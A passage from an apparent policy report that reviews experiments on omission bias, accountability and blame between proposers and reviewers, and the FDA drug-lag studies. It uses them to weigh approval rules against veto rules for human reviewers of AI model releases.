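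Takers let the timer expire more often in a version of the game where a third person could fine them up to 30 cents. The psychologist Jonathan Baron noted in a blog comment on the experiment, *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), that people had often taken the 90 cents openly when they did not expect to be punished. DeScioli and colleagues concluded that preferring omissions is better described as a strategy than a bias.

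A veto-holder's deadline works like the timer in the game. A reviewer who privately thinks a release is dangerous but fears management's anger can let a thirty-day deadline pass and say afterwards that there wasn't enough time. The game also shows that people will give up a little money, and cost someone else more, to make a choice look like a failure to choose.

The strategy works only if observers are lenient towards silence, and they aren't always. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of games that 580 people played for real money. Some players could press a button to gain money at a victim's expense, while others could press a button to pay to undo a victim's loss. If the harm went ahead, a bystander could propose fines, which the victim then accepted or refused.

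In the first main study, with 210 people, bystanders proposed fines in 54% of the rounds in which they could. Most of these proposals punished both the harmful act and the failure to undo it. Bystanders punished only the act in 11% to 15% of rounds, depending on the version of the game, and only the omission in 5%. Of the bystanders who ever proposed a fine, 78% punished an omission at least once, far more than the researchers had expected.

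The fines give a rough measure of the omission discount. When bystanders in the first study fined someone who was solely responsible, the average was 7.9 units for an act and 6.4 for an omission, a ratio of about 0.8. In a second study, with 138 people, the average fines were 4.2 and 1.2, a ratio of about 0.3. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the first leaves out people who weren't fined, but they suggest that the discount varies a great deal with the setting.

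### Roles with a duty to act

A veto-holder, like a lifeguard, has the job of stepping in, whereas nobody had hired John to protect Lendl's health. Some students who rated the witness's silence as badly as her lie said she had a duty to tell the truth. Others excused John, saying it wasn't his responsibility to warn Lendl.

*Social roles and the moral judgement of acts and omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reported that the gap between judgements of harmful acts and omissions narrowed when a person's role carried more responsibility for the one who was harmed. Yeung and colleagues found some indication of the same pattern across studies, but only after compensating for the small number of samples, and their statistical models gave conflicting results. The pattern is plausible, but these results don't show how much of the gap would remain for a professional reviewer.

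The punishment games suggest how a duty might work. After the game, Handfield and colleagues asked players how fair it was to punish harmful acts and harmful omissions. About half thought it fairer to punish the act, while 30% thought both equally fair. In the researchers' statistical model, players who saw the largest difference in fairness spent 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while those who thought both equally fair spent 0.6 more. Players may have been justifying what they had already done, but the pattern fits the view that people punish an omission when they think it broke a rule.

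Handfield and colleagues illustrate the point with plants that die because nobody watered them. If Bob had promised to water them, people pick out his failure as the cause, even though everyone else failed to water them too. A charter that requires the reviewer to examine every release, and to object above a stated level of risk, would work like Bob's promise. Merely permitting the reviewer to object would leave much more room for excuses. The requirement should therefore make a veto-holder less deferential without changing the default. Under an approval rule, a duty to answer within a set time should similarly make it harder for the reviewer to hold up a product by ignoring it.

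### Accountable judges of a new drug

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged others or made choices they would not have to defend. But reviewers are *accountable*, meaning they expect to have to justify their decisions to someone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability for decades, said in an interview (Beck, 2017) that it "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

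Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied the situation closest to a product reviewer's. They asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market, and tested how these judgments were affected by the risk of side effects, the expected benefits, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether the judges felt accountable.

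People accepted drugs more readily when the risks were lower and the benefits greater. They tolerated the least risk when a drug was not yet on sale and they expected to answer for their decision. If such a drug posed a moderate or high risk, these people were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it took.

The same judges also thought about the problem in more complex ways, seeing more sides of it and connecting them, so laziness doesn't explain the delay. An organisation that makes its reviewers accountable might therefore get both better analysis and slower decisions.

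This would affect releases differently depending on the default. Under an approval rule, a reviewer who refuses the risk, delays the decision or passes it on keeps the product off the market. Under a veto rule, refusing the risk still stops the release, but delaying lets the product through when the deadline passes, and passing the decision up to the chief executive probably lets it through too. The same anxious reviewer could therefore look too cautious under an approval rule and too deferential under a veto rule.

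The judges' greater tolerance for drugs already on sale does not directly show how people would act under a veto rule, because those drugs have patients who would miss them, while a new product has no users yet, although it will soon have some if nobody objects. Accountable people who mainly fear changing the status quo would veto the product, as they would an unsold drug, while those who mainly fear acting would let it through. The experiments that separated inaction from the status quo suggest that both fears matter, but that the fear of acting is stronger. The drug finding applies more directly to withdrawals, since a reviewer who would never have approved a model might hesitate to recall it once people had come to rely on it.

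Tetlock and Boettger attribute the results to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and a political motive, which reinforce each other. The political motive arises because a new drug creates identifiable victims, and accountable decision makers want to avoid being blamed by them. Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, found that accountability reduced loss aversion, apparently because people thought harder, which casts doubt on the first cause. If that holds for drug decisions, blame avoidance must explain more of the result. An organisation can probably change who gets blamed more easily than how its reviewers feel about losses.

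Tetlock and Boettger were reluctant to call their judges irrational, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework may look reasonable in another. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many could defend refusing the drug. But refusing it was too cautious if the goal was to minimise expected harm.

### When the reviewer knows what the audience wants

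A reviewer inside a company usually knows that the chief executive wants to launch, and an earlier experiment suggests that this knowledge could matter as much as the default. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were consistently liberal, consistently conservative or unknown to them. About half wrote down their thoughts on each issue before giving an opinion, and the others did so afterwards.

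People who wrote their thoughts first shifted their opinions towards their audience's views. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers were more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.8, those expecting a liberal audience 5.5, and those expecting a conservative one 4.4. People who didn't know their audience's views held opinions close to the anonymous group's, but they thought about the issues in the most complex way, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections from every side.

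Participants who gave their opinions first showed no significant shift. Instead, accountability led them to write simpler and more one-sided thoughts, as if preparing to defend what they had already said.

Reviewers who answer to management would probably defer to it. Under a veto rule, conformity and omission bias would then both favour letting the launch go ahead. Under an approval rule, conformity would favour signing to please the chief executive, while omission bias would favour not signing. A reviewer who answered to an outside board with unknown views might think more carefully under either rule.

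People shifted towards the audience's position only after writing down their thoughts, and the shift shrank when the researchers adjusted for what those thoughts said. The experimenters had expected an automatic shift, whether or not people had time to think, but people seem to have partly reasoned their way towards that position. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on written reasons, because a reviewer who drafts them while expecting to defend them to the chief executive may become sincerely persuaded that the release is safe. It might help to have reviewers record a risk estimate before management makes its case, although they might then defend that estimate against good new evidence.

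The audience in this experiment was a fellow participant with no power over anyone's career, so pressure from an employer could well be stronger. But people may find it easier to soften an opinion on the death penalty than to ignore a failed safety test.

Reviewers may also care about audiences other than management. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, used a simulated meeting about advertising copy to study accountability among advertising professionals. Account managers and researchers tend to have supervisors who favour numbers and analysis, while creative staff answer to people who favour empathy and personal judgment. Brown argued that having to justify decisions can push each group towards its own way of deciding and make agreement harder. Similarly, a safety reviewer who cares most about the respect of other safety researchers might become more cautious when asked to explain a decision,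 even if the company employs them.

### From students to professional reviewers

Brown studied professionals, but most of the other experiments used students or people recruited online, who spent about an hour on problems outside their experience. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A reviewer who could lose their job has far more reason to fear blame than a student does, and has probably seen what happened to colleagues who made unpopular decisions. But professionals also have training, written criteria and years of similar cases to compare, which might make them less sensitive to whether an error looks like an act rather than an omission.

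Vignettes also give participants information that a real reviewer would have to find out. Participants read what John knew and intended, and the treatment problem includes the exact chance of brain damage. Real reviewers can choose how hard to look for evidence, and a reviewer who fears blame may prefer not to look. A questionnaire can't reproduce that choice or a six-month delay. The direct test would be to give experienced reviewers the same file under an approval rule and a veto rule, and none of these experiments did that.

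### Judging reviewers by process or by results

Much of a reviewer's fear of blame comes from being judged by results, since even a sound approval can end in disaster. The vignette experiments give mixed evidence on how much results affect moral judgment. In 1991, only 8 of the 57 students thought worse of John when his plan worked than when it failed, and in the replication the outcome again made little difference to judgments of his morality. But people judged the witness more harshly when an innocent driver was fined. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, nearly as large as the difference between how they judged her for lying and for staying silent.

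One remedy is to judge reviewers by how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) instead of by what happened afterwards (*outcome accountability*). Many researchers had recommended process accountability, largely based on short laboratory tasks. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two over ten months in a forecasting tournament, where 1,850 participants gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as a North Korean long-range missile test.

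The researchers randomly assigned each forecaster to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally. The process score rewarded forecasters for habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making more forecasts per question, and included other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 2, and someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

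| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Both equally | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, though Chang and colleagues did not assign people to it at random from the same pool. Forecasters judged on process did, however, write explanations that were more useful to other people. That would have some value in a review team whose members need to learn from each other's files.

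Judging by results is less simple for release reviews than for forecasts, because a reviewer finds out only what happened with products that were released. The forecasters found out what happened on every question, whether or not they had expected the event. If an organisation judged its reviewers on the results of released products alone, they would face no penalty for wrongful holds and would have every reason to hold.

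A scoring rule like Brier's can at least penalise reviewers who exaggerate the danger of released products, but serious harm may be too rare for the scores to be informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that each release carries a true risk of 1%, and that one reviewer always estimates 1% while another always estimates 5%. After 100 releases, there would still be about an 8% chance that the accurate reviewer had not scored better. Few AI developers will release that many major models under the same reviewer. When a reviewer holds a release, there is usually no result to score, so the organisation has to judge the process instead. The reviewer can then escape blame for a bad decision by showing that they followed the procedure.

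## Experiments on who is blamed when one party proposes and another can stop it

Most of the stories and games described so far have a single wrongdoer. A harmful release involves at least two people, one who wanted it and one who could have stopped it, and observers have to divide the blame between them. Economists have studied that division with variants of the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to share money with others who have no say. In these variants, the people who lose out can deduct money from whomever they hold responsible, and economists use the size of the deduction as a measure of blame.

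### Handing over the decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose an even split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and a partner, B, and 1 point each to two receivers. A could instead hand the decision to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could pay 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the other players.

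The table shows the average deductions after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points deducted from A | Points deducted from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A handed over the decision | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| B, in a version where A could not choose the unfair split alone | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A die, in a version where A could hand the decision to chance | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the decision to B cut A's punishment by about 70%. Receivers took about 5 points from the pair in either case, so most of the blame moved to B.

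In the main version, A could go ahead alone or involve B, like a chief executive who may launch a product without asking anyone. In the third row, which is closer to an approval rule, A received 35% of the pair's punishment, compared with 25% in the main version. So a signed approval should move most of the blame for a wrongful release to the reviewer, but perhaps a little less when management had to ask for it.

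These figures may overstate the protection that management would get. A made no recommendation to B, whereas management asks the reviewer to approve a product. B also gained as much from the unfair split as A did, which would not be true of a reviewer on a fixed salary.

The die chose the unfair split 40% of the time. A still lost fewer points by using it than by choosing the unfair split in person, for which receivers in that version took 4.64 points. But the die protected A much less than a human partner did. A launch that depends on a fixed test score might likewise protect management from blame less than one that a named reviewer has approved.

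Players in A's position seem to have understood this. When receivers could punish, 56% handed over the decision, compared with 17% when receivers could not. Handing it over was also the most profitable choice, earning A an average of 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for the even split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game for ten rounds, those in A's position handed over the decision more often as they gained experience, and receivers did not learn to blame A more.

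Shifting blame can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell receivers about an unfair split. When blame could be shifted and the spokesperson delivered the news, receivers punished both more often and more heavily. A company that makes its head of safety announce the chief executive's decision to launch could therefore make things worse for both.

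### Reviewers with nothing to decide

B could have chosen the even split. Oexl's doctoral thesis describes an experiment, run with Zachary Grossman, that removed this option. One player could divide $20 or pass the choice to an intermediary, who had only unfair divisions to choose from. Players who acted selfishly through the intermediary lost less to punishment, and earned more, than those who did so directly. Recipients also punished the intermediary more when the intermediary chose than when the first player did, although the intermediary had no fair division to choose.

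In another version, the intermediary could only start a random draw between the unfair divisions, and this brought no extra punishment. Making a choice seems to attract blame, even when the choice can't prevent the harm. A reviewer who can't stop a launch but chooses between a staged release and an immediate one might therefore be blamed for the launch itself, while a reviewer who only forwards the file probably wouldn't be.

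In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) used an intermediary who couldn't refuse to take part. The first player could split $10 with a poorer player, or sell the intermediary the right to split it, at a price the first player set. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings, but nobody else's. Although the poorer player got nothing in either case, the 64 participants deducted an average of $5.22 from a first player who kept the whole $10, and $4.30 from one who sold the right for $10.

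A go-between with no say reduced the first player's punishment by about 18%, far less than the 70% reduction A got in Zurich by handing over a real decision. The comparison is loose because the games differ in other ways too, but it suggests that management gains more from a reviewer who could have refused. Coffman's effect also depended on the setting, since involving a third party made no significant difference in a related game about taking money instead of keeping it.

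*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) asked participants about an oil spill involving a faulty rig. They held the company that had made the decisions about the rig more responsible than the company that had installed it. A reviewer's share of blame may therefore depend on whether people see the signature as a decision to release or as a step in carrying out management's decision.

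### When a release needs two yeses

Under an approval rule, management says yes first and the reviewer's yes settles the matter. *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) studied how much extra blame falls on the person whose vote settles the outcome, called the *pivotal* voter. Three voters chose publicly, one after another, between splitting 30 points equally with three receivers and an unequal split that gave each voter 9 points and each receiver 1. The majority decided, and one receiver could again pay a point to deduct up to seven from the voters.

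With 144 participants, the average deductions after an unequal split were:

- 2.12 points from the pivotal voter
- 1.72 points from a voter who had chosen the unequal split without settling the result
- 0.86 points from a third voter who chose it when the result was already settled
- 0.15 points from a voter who had chosen the equal split

Pivotal voters received extra blame mainly when the first two voters had disagreed. When the third voter broke such a tie in favor of the unequal split, receivers took clearly more from that voter than from the other supporter of the unequal split. When the first two voters agreed on the unequal split and the third opposed it, receivers took nearly the same amount from the first (1.86 points) and the second (1.92 points). The second case looks more like management proposing a release and a reviewer approving it. A reviewer who overrides a colleague's objection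 would probably be blamed more.

Some voters tried to avoid casting the deciding vote. Of those who would choose the unequal split when their vote was decisive, about a fifth voted differently when they could leave the decision to a later voter. Safety committee members who vote in turn could do the same.

Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, ran a modified version with 270 participants in Hamburg and found the reverse order of blame. Receivers took 2.30 points from the first voter to choose an unequal split and 1.82 from the pivotal voter. But when Kraus included all the possible motives for punishment in one statistical model, being pivotal had the larger and more reliable effect. Only 20% of the Hamburg groups ended with an unequal split, compared with 67% in Zurich, so being the first to choose one may have looked worse in Hamburg. Together, the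 two experiments suggest that management and an approving reviewer would each get a substantial share of the blame, but they don't establish whose would be larger.

### Proposers and unused vetoes

*Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, added a proposer, a role missing from those voting games. In each round, five decision makers with unequal numbers of votes divided about £25 between themselves and 18 to 20 recipients. One of the five proposed a division, which needed 51 of the 100 votes to pass. Each recipient then had 30 points to deduct from the decision makers at no cost.

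After selfish divisions, about 80% of the recipients' responses targeted the proposer without regard to how many votes anyone had. The player with the most votes also attracted extra punishment. In some rounds that player had 53 votes, so no proposal could pass without them, but Duch and colleagues found that this veto brought no punishment beyond what the player's number of votes already predicted.

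A player with 53 votes could pass any proposal alone as well as block it, and the rules did not allow abstentions, so this player must have voted for any selfish division that passed. The results therefore don't show that observers excuse someone who merely fails to use a veto. The researchers' statistical model also put such players' share of the punishment for a typical selfish division at about 85%, even when someone else had proposed it, though this estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw count of recipients who targeted only the proposer.

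A second experiment, with 24 participants, varied what happened if a selfish proposal failed. In some rounds everyone then received £1, and in others the decision makers and recipients all got nothing. In both kinds of round, recipients took between 13 and 15 points from the proposer, whether or not the proposal had passed, and no more than about 2 from each of the other decision makers. The proposal always needed a majority, so the experiment varied only what happened after a rejection and couldn't test whether blame depends on who has to act. The results suggest that people may blame management for proposing a dangerous release even if the reviewer stops it.

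Recipients might have singled out the proposer only because they were angry and needed a target. To check, Duch and colleagues asked 1,004 people in Britain to guess how five decision makers had divided a donation between two charities. Other things being equal, people expected the result to be closer to the proposer's wishes, but they gave no extra weight to the wishes of someone with a veto. So they appear to believe that proposers have more influence. However, Kraus cites work by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people did not punish agenda control itself, but judged it by how they themselves fared.

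Duch and colleagues suggest omission bias as one explanation for their results, since a veto-holder who does nothing seems more passive than a proposer. They did not test this. Kraus's experiment came closer to testing it, because voters could produce a result by doing nothing. The computer preselected one of the two splits and recorded it as a voter's choice if the voter did not act within 30 seconds. It preselected the equal split for some groups and the unequal split for others.

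In Kraus's model, being pivotal added 0.95 points to a voter's punishment when the unequal split required an active choice, but only 0.51 when it was the default. The default did not similarly reduce punishment for the first voter to choose an unequal split. If this applies to releases, reviewers would be blamed less for not using a veto than for signing an approval, while management would be blamed about equally under both rules.

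The difference is smaller in the raw averages. Receivers took 1.98 points from pivotal voters when the unequal split required an active choice and 1.53 when it was the default, a ratio of about 0.77. If the omission discount for a silent release were also 0.77, the official who fears a wrongful release nine times as much as a wrongful hold would tolerate a 13% chance of harm under a veto rule, compared with 10% without the discount.

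Even that small change is uncertain. The two averages come from 35 and 19 groups, and the effect of the default largely disappeared once Kraus controlled for other motives for punishment. Kraus also grouped voters who deliberately clicked on the default with those who let the time run out, which could hide a larger reduction in punishment for those who did nothing. The default applied to every voter in the experiment, whereas management has to act to propose a release under either rule.

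### The experiment that is still needed

None of these experiments compares a reviewer who approves a proposal with one who fails to object to it. They also measure blame only for the equivalent of a wrongful release. The equal split costs the decision makers money, but they cannot punish anyone for it, so no participant is in the position of a chief executive who can punish a reviewer for a delay.

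The harm in these games is also usually certain once someone chooses the unfair split, while a release may or may not cause harm. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), one player chose between a lottery and a safe payment for another player, who then divided money between the chooser and a third person. People blamed the chooser for events the chooser was not responsible for. The default might change how much of this kind of blame a reviewer gets.

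A direct test would need a manager, a reviewer and some bystanders. The manager proposes a project that pays the manager well but may cost the bystanders money or earn them some. The reviewer, on a fixed wage, sees a report on the chances of each outcome. In half the groups, the project goes ahead only if the reviewer presses "approve" within a minute. In the other half, it goes ahead unless the reviewer presses "block". The report, the time limit and the effort of pressing a button are the same in every group. Bystanders know the rule, see what the reviewer did and can pay to deduct money from the manager and the reviewer separately.

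The omission discount for wrongful releases would be the average deduction from reviewers who silently let a harmful project through, divided by the average deduction from those who approved one. To measure the discount for wrongful holds, the experimenter would reveal what a stopped project would have earned and let both the manager and the bystanders punish the reviewer. Another version would require the reviewer to press either "objection" or "no objection", to show whether people treat a recorded "no objection" like a signature. Harmful projects might be rare, as unequal splits were in Hamburg, so the experimenter should ask everyone in advance what they would deduct after each possible outcome.

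## The FDA drug-lag studies and the 1962 change of default

In October 1962, the US Congress changed the default for new drugs. Until then, a new drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time, but afterwards it stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Over the next decade, far fewer new drugs reached American patients, and many arrived later than in Britain. Critics named this delay the *drug lag* and have cited it ever since as evidence that a reviewer whose approval is required will be too cautious.

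### From a sixty-day deadline to a required approval

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) required companies to file an application with reports of safety tests before selling a new drug. The application took effect 60 days after filing unless officials postponed that date in writing, to at most 180 days after filing, or refused the application after offering the company a hearing.

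This was a veto rule, but the burden of proof lay with the company. Officials had to refuse a drug if the tests failed to show that it was safe, or if there was too little information to tell. Unlike OSHA in the later benzene case, they did not have to prove danger. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey was working under this rule when she kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market, before its link to severe birth defects became known.

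Once an application took effect, the burden of proof moved to the FDA. It could suspend a drug already on sale only if new evidence showed it was unsafe or if the application contained a false statement. A reviewer who missed the deadline therefore also lost the stronger legal position. The workload made missed deadlines a real risk. According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, which works out at more than 500 a year.

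The *Drug Amendments of 1962* made approval a condition of sale. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but, according to the FDA's account of the law, an application no longer took effect automatically. A transitional clause, reproduced on the FDA's website, declared that applications already "effective" now counted as "approved", even if officials had merely not objected to them.

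Margaret Hamburg, a later commissioner, said in an FDA article that the amendments ended the agency's days as "a helpless bystander". That description is too strong for safety, since the old law let officials refuse a drug for lack of information, but it is fairer for effectiveness. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, notes that the FDA considered whether a drug worked when judging its safety, but could not require a company to supply evidence of effectiveness.

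### Three estimates of the lag

In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) describe his method in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman assumed that the supply of new drugs follows demand after a delay, and measured demand using figures such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, projected it forward, and attributed any shortfall in new drugs to the amendments.

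Peltzman's model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, close to the earlier average of 40, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page critical of the agency. Grabowski and colleagues counted 233 new chemical entities, meaning compounds never before sold as medicines, in 1957–61 (about 47 a year), but only 93 in 1962–66 (19 a year) and 76 in 1967–71 (15 a year). Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers.

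Having fewer drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were ineffective, so Peltzman tested whether doctors had been buying ineffective drugs before 1962. If they had, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. Demand four years after a drug's launch was much the same as at the start, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman put the saving from fewer ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year, against losses of $300–400 million from reduced supplies of drugs and information and $50 million from weaker competition. By this estimate, consumers were worse off by $250–350 million a year.

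William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that came onto the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. *Deadly Overcaution*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that 98 drugs were available in only one of the two countries, 77 of them in Britain. Drugs that reached both countries arrived in the United States an average of six months earlier than in Britain in 1962–65, but 15 months later in 1966–71.

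Getting drugs first is an advantage only if the drugs are good. Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them, surveyed doctors in both countries, and estimated the harm from side effects in Britain. British doctors thought the drugs were important, while most American doctors had not heard of them. Wardell concluded that the United States had "lost more than it has gained" by its caution.

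Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the American law from worldwide changes in drug research. Britain began to review the safety of drugs before marketing in 1963, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and brought to market at home per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices. It assumes that drugs launched five years after the spending.

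| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, American productivity fell about sixfold and British productivity about threefold. If the British fall reflects every cause except the 1962 amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. 
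A statistical model based on the assumption that American productivity would otherwise have declined at the British rate gave similar results, with different versions estimating that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. Grabowski and colleagues described this as at least a doubling, though their lowest estimate is slightly less than that.

### Objections and replies

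At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials argued that the total number of new drugs was the wrong measure, because the number of truly significant ones had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that "significant" was a matter of opinion, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a clear shift. Grabowski and colleagues looked at sales instead, and found that drugs launched in 1957–61 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those launched in 1967–71 made up only 5.5% at the end of theirs. But sales understate the value of a drug for a rare disease, and Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, doubted that doctors' prescriptions showed what a drug was worth.

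The officials also testified that Americans were not missing any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this claim is nearly circular, because in practice the FDA "knew" a drug was safe and effective when it had enough evidence to approve it. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the agency's Bureau of Drugs, partly withdrew the claim. He told senators that some drugs sold only abroad offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and that the law's standards made any lag in important drugs inevitable.

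The value of individual drugs remained hard to settle. Wardell later claimed that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Donald Kennedy, then FDA commissioner, defended the delay in approving drugs of this type, saying that some of them might cause tumours. Seidman adds that practolol and a similar drug turned out to have other side effects after their introduction in Britain.

 

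Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner before Kennedy, argued in 1974 that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and that new drugs were becoming rarer in England, France and Germany too. Grabowski and colleagues replied that these falls partly reflected the American one, because many drugs sold in Britain came from American laboratories, so they counted only each country's own discoveries. The economist Martin Baily had earlier used a model to find that both regulation and the depletion of research opportunities mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, Baily's measure of depletion lost almost all its effect. This casts doubt on the measure more than on depletion itself, since something other than American law must explain much of Britain's threefold fall.

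Thalidomide is another possible cause. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the 1973 hearings that it had frightened doctors and companies away from adventurous new drugs, and would have done so even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The comparison with Britain partly controls for this effect, because thalidomide had been sold there and should have caused at least as much alarm.

Grabowski and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that would make the law's effect look small. For example, they attributed none of Britain's decline before 1971 to regulation. The starting level is the weakest part of their analysis because they had British figures for only two years before 1962, and two unusually good or bad years could change the result considerably.

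### Everything else that changed in 1962

Even a perfect comparison with Britain would measure the effect of the whole law. The FDA's list of the main changes includes approval before sale, proof of effectiveness and well-controlled clinical studies. The amendments also gave the agency power over human trials and made it easier to withdraw a drug, because officials now needed to find only that new evidence left its safety unproven. The default, the burden of proof and the standard of evidence all changed together, so none of the three studies can isolate the effect of the default. They could have done so only if Congress had required approval without changing the evidence rules, or had tightened the evidence rules and kept the sixty-day deadline.

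The cost of a new drug is also a poor measure of how reviewers behave, because companies do most of their spending before a reviewer sees the final application. Review time is a better measure. Grabowski and colleagues report that the average rose from seven months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967. But applications also grew much longer. Seidman cites the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Under any default, a conscientious reviewer with no fear of blame would have taken longer over the 1968 application than over the earlier ones.

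The seven-month average is longer than the 180 days that the old law allowed, so many drugs can't have gone on sale simply because the deadline passed. Officials presumably could suspend the deadline, for example by telling a company that its file was incomplete. If so, the old veto rule already worked partly like an approval rule, and the default changed less in practice than on paper.

Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in productivity after Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, productivity fell faster than in the United States. This suggests that demands for evidence reduced the supply of drugs more than having a reviewer alone did, though a few years of data from one country can't establish it.

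### Hearings and unseen victims

Many critics nevertheless attribute the lag to fear of blame, and they often quote Schmidt, the FDA commissioner. He said that he could not find a single congressional hearing in the FDA's history into a failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman quotes this from the record of Senate hearings in 1974. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's article quotes a longer, differently worded version from a 1983 book by Grabowski and Vernon. In that version, Schmidt adds that officials who approve a controversial drug are likely to face investigation. He probably made the point more than once, perhaps including in his October 1974 speech to the National Press Club, "The FDA Today: Critics, Congress, and Consumerism", which Grabowski and colleagues cite for a different remark.

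Schmidt was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in fewer hostile hearings. His remark describes what Congress did but doesn't establish how much it affected reviewers. There was also pressure to approve drugs. In 1974, eleven FDA scientists charged that their superiors backed them when they recommended approval but often harassed them when they questioned a drug.

Sam Kazman, who wrote the Institute's article in about 1990, says the imbalance arises because wrongful holds are hard to see. People who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it exists, though AIDS patients were an exception because they followed the research and organised. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, from another site critical of the agency, adds that a wrongful release tends to get corrected, because the injuries lead to complaints and a medical review. A wrongful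 hold prompts neither and can last for years.

Kazman tried to count the unseen victims. Misoprostol prevents stomach ulcers caused by common painkillers, and the FDA estimated that such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. Since the drug was reportedly 94% effective and the review took nine and a half months, Kazman calculated that earlier approval could have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because it assumes that everyone at risk would have taken the drug at once, as Kazman partly concedes. It also treats the whole review as avoidable delay, although any review takes some time.

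Unseen victims alone can't explain why the United States fell behind Britain. A British patient who died for lack of a new drug was just as invisible, and British officials had seen thalidomide's victims at home. If blame caused the difference, it must have come from something more specifically American, such as congressional hearings or the duty to sign an approval. Seidman also notes that a preference for visible victims can lead to too little protection when the victims of a danger are hard to identify. Governments spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer.

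*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2014, the working version of a 2015 article) connects the FDA's caution to errors of commission and omission. In its model, a drug's benefits raise a patient's chance of survival by i, and its side effects lower it by r. Someone who wants only to save lives approves the drug whenever i is greater than r. Someone who minds killing more than failing to save multiplies r by a weight w. If w is 1.5, a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% is only just acceptable. In the terms used earlier, this weight is an omission discount of about 0.67.

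The figure of 1.5 is an illustration, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that outsiders can't readily observe how the FDA balances risks and benefits. Their most direct evidence comes from a training course they gave FDA officials in the early 1980s. Asked why they didn't want to base decisions on uncertain risk estimates, the officials most often answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. Testimony from people who did the job is rare, but this is a recollection from three decades later, with no count of the answers.

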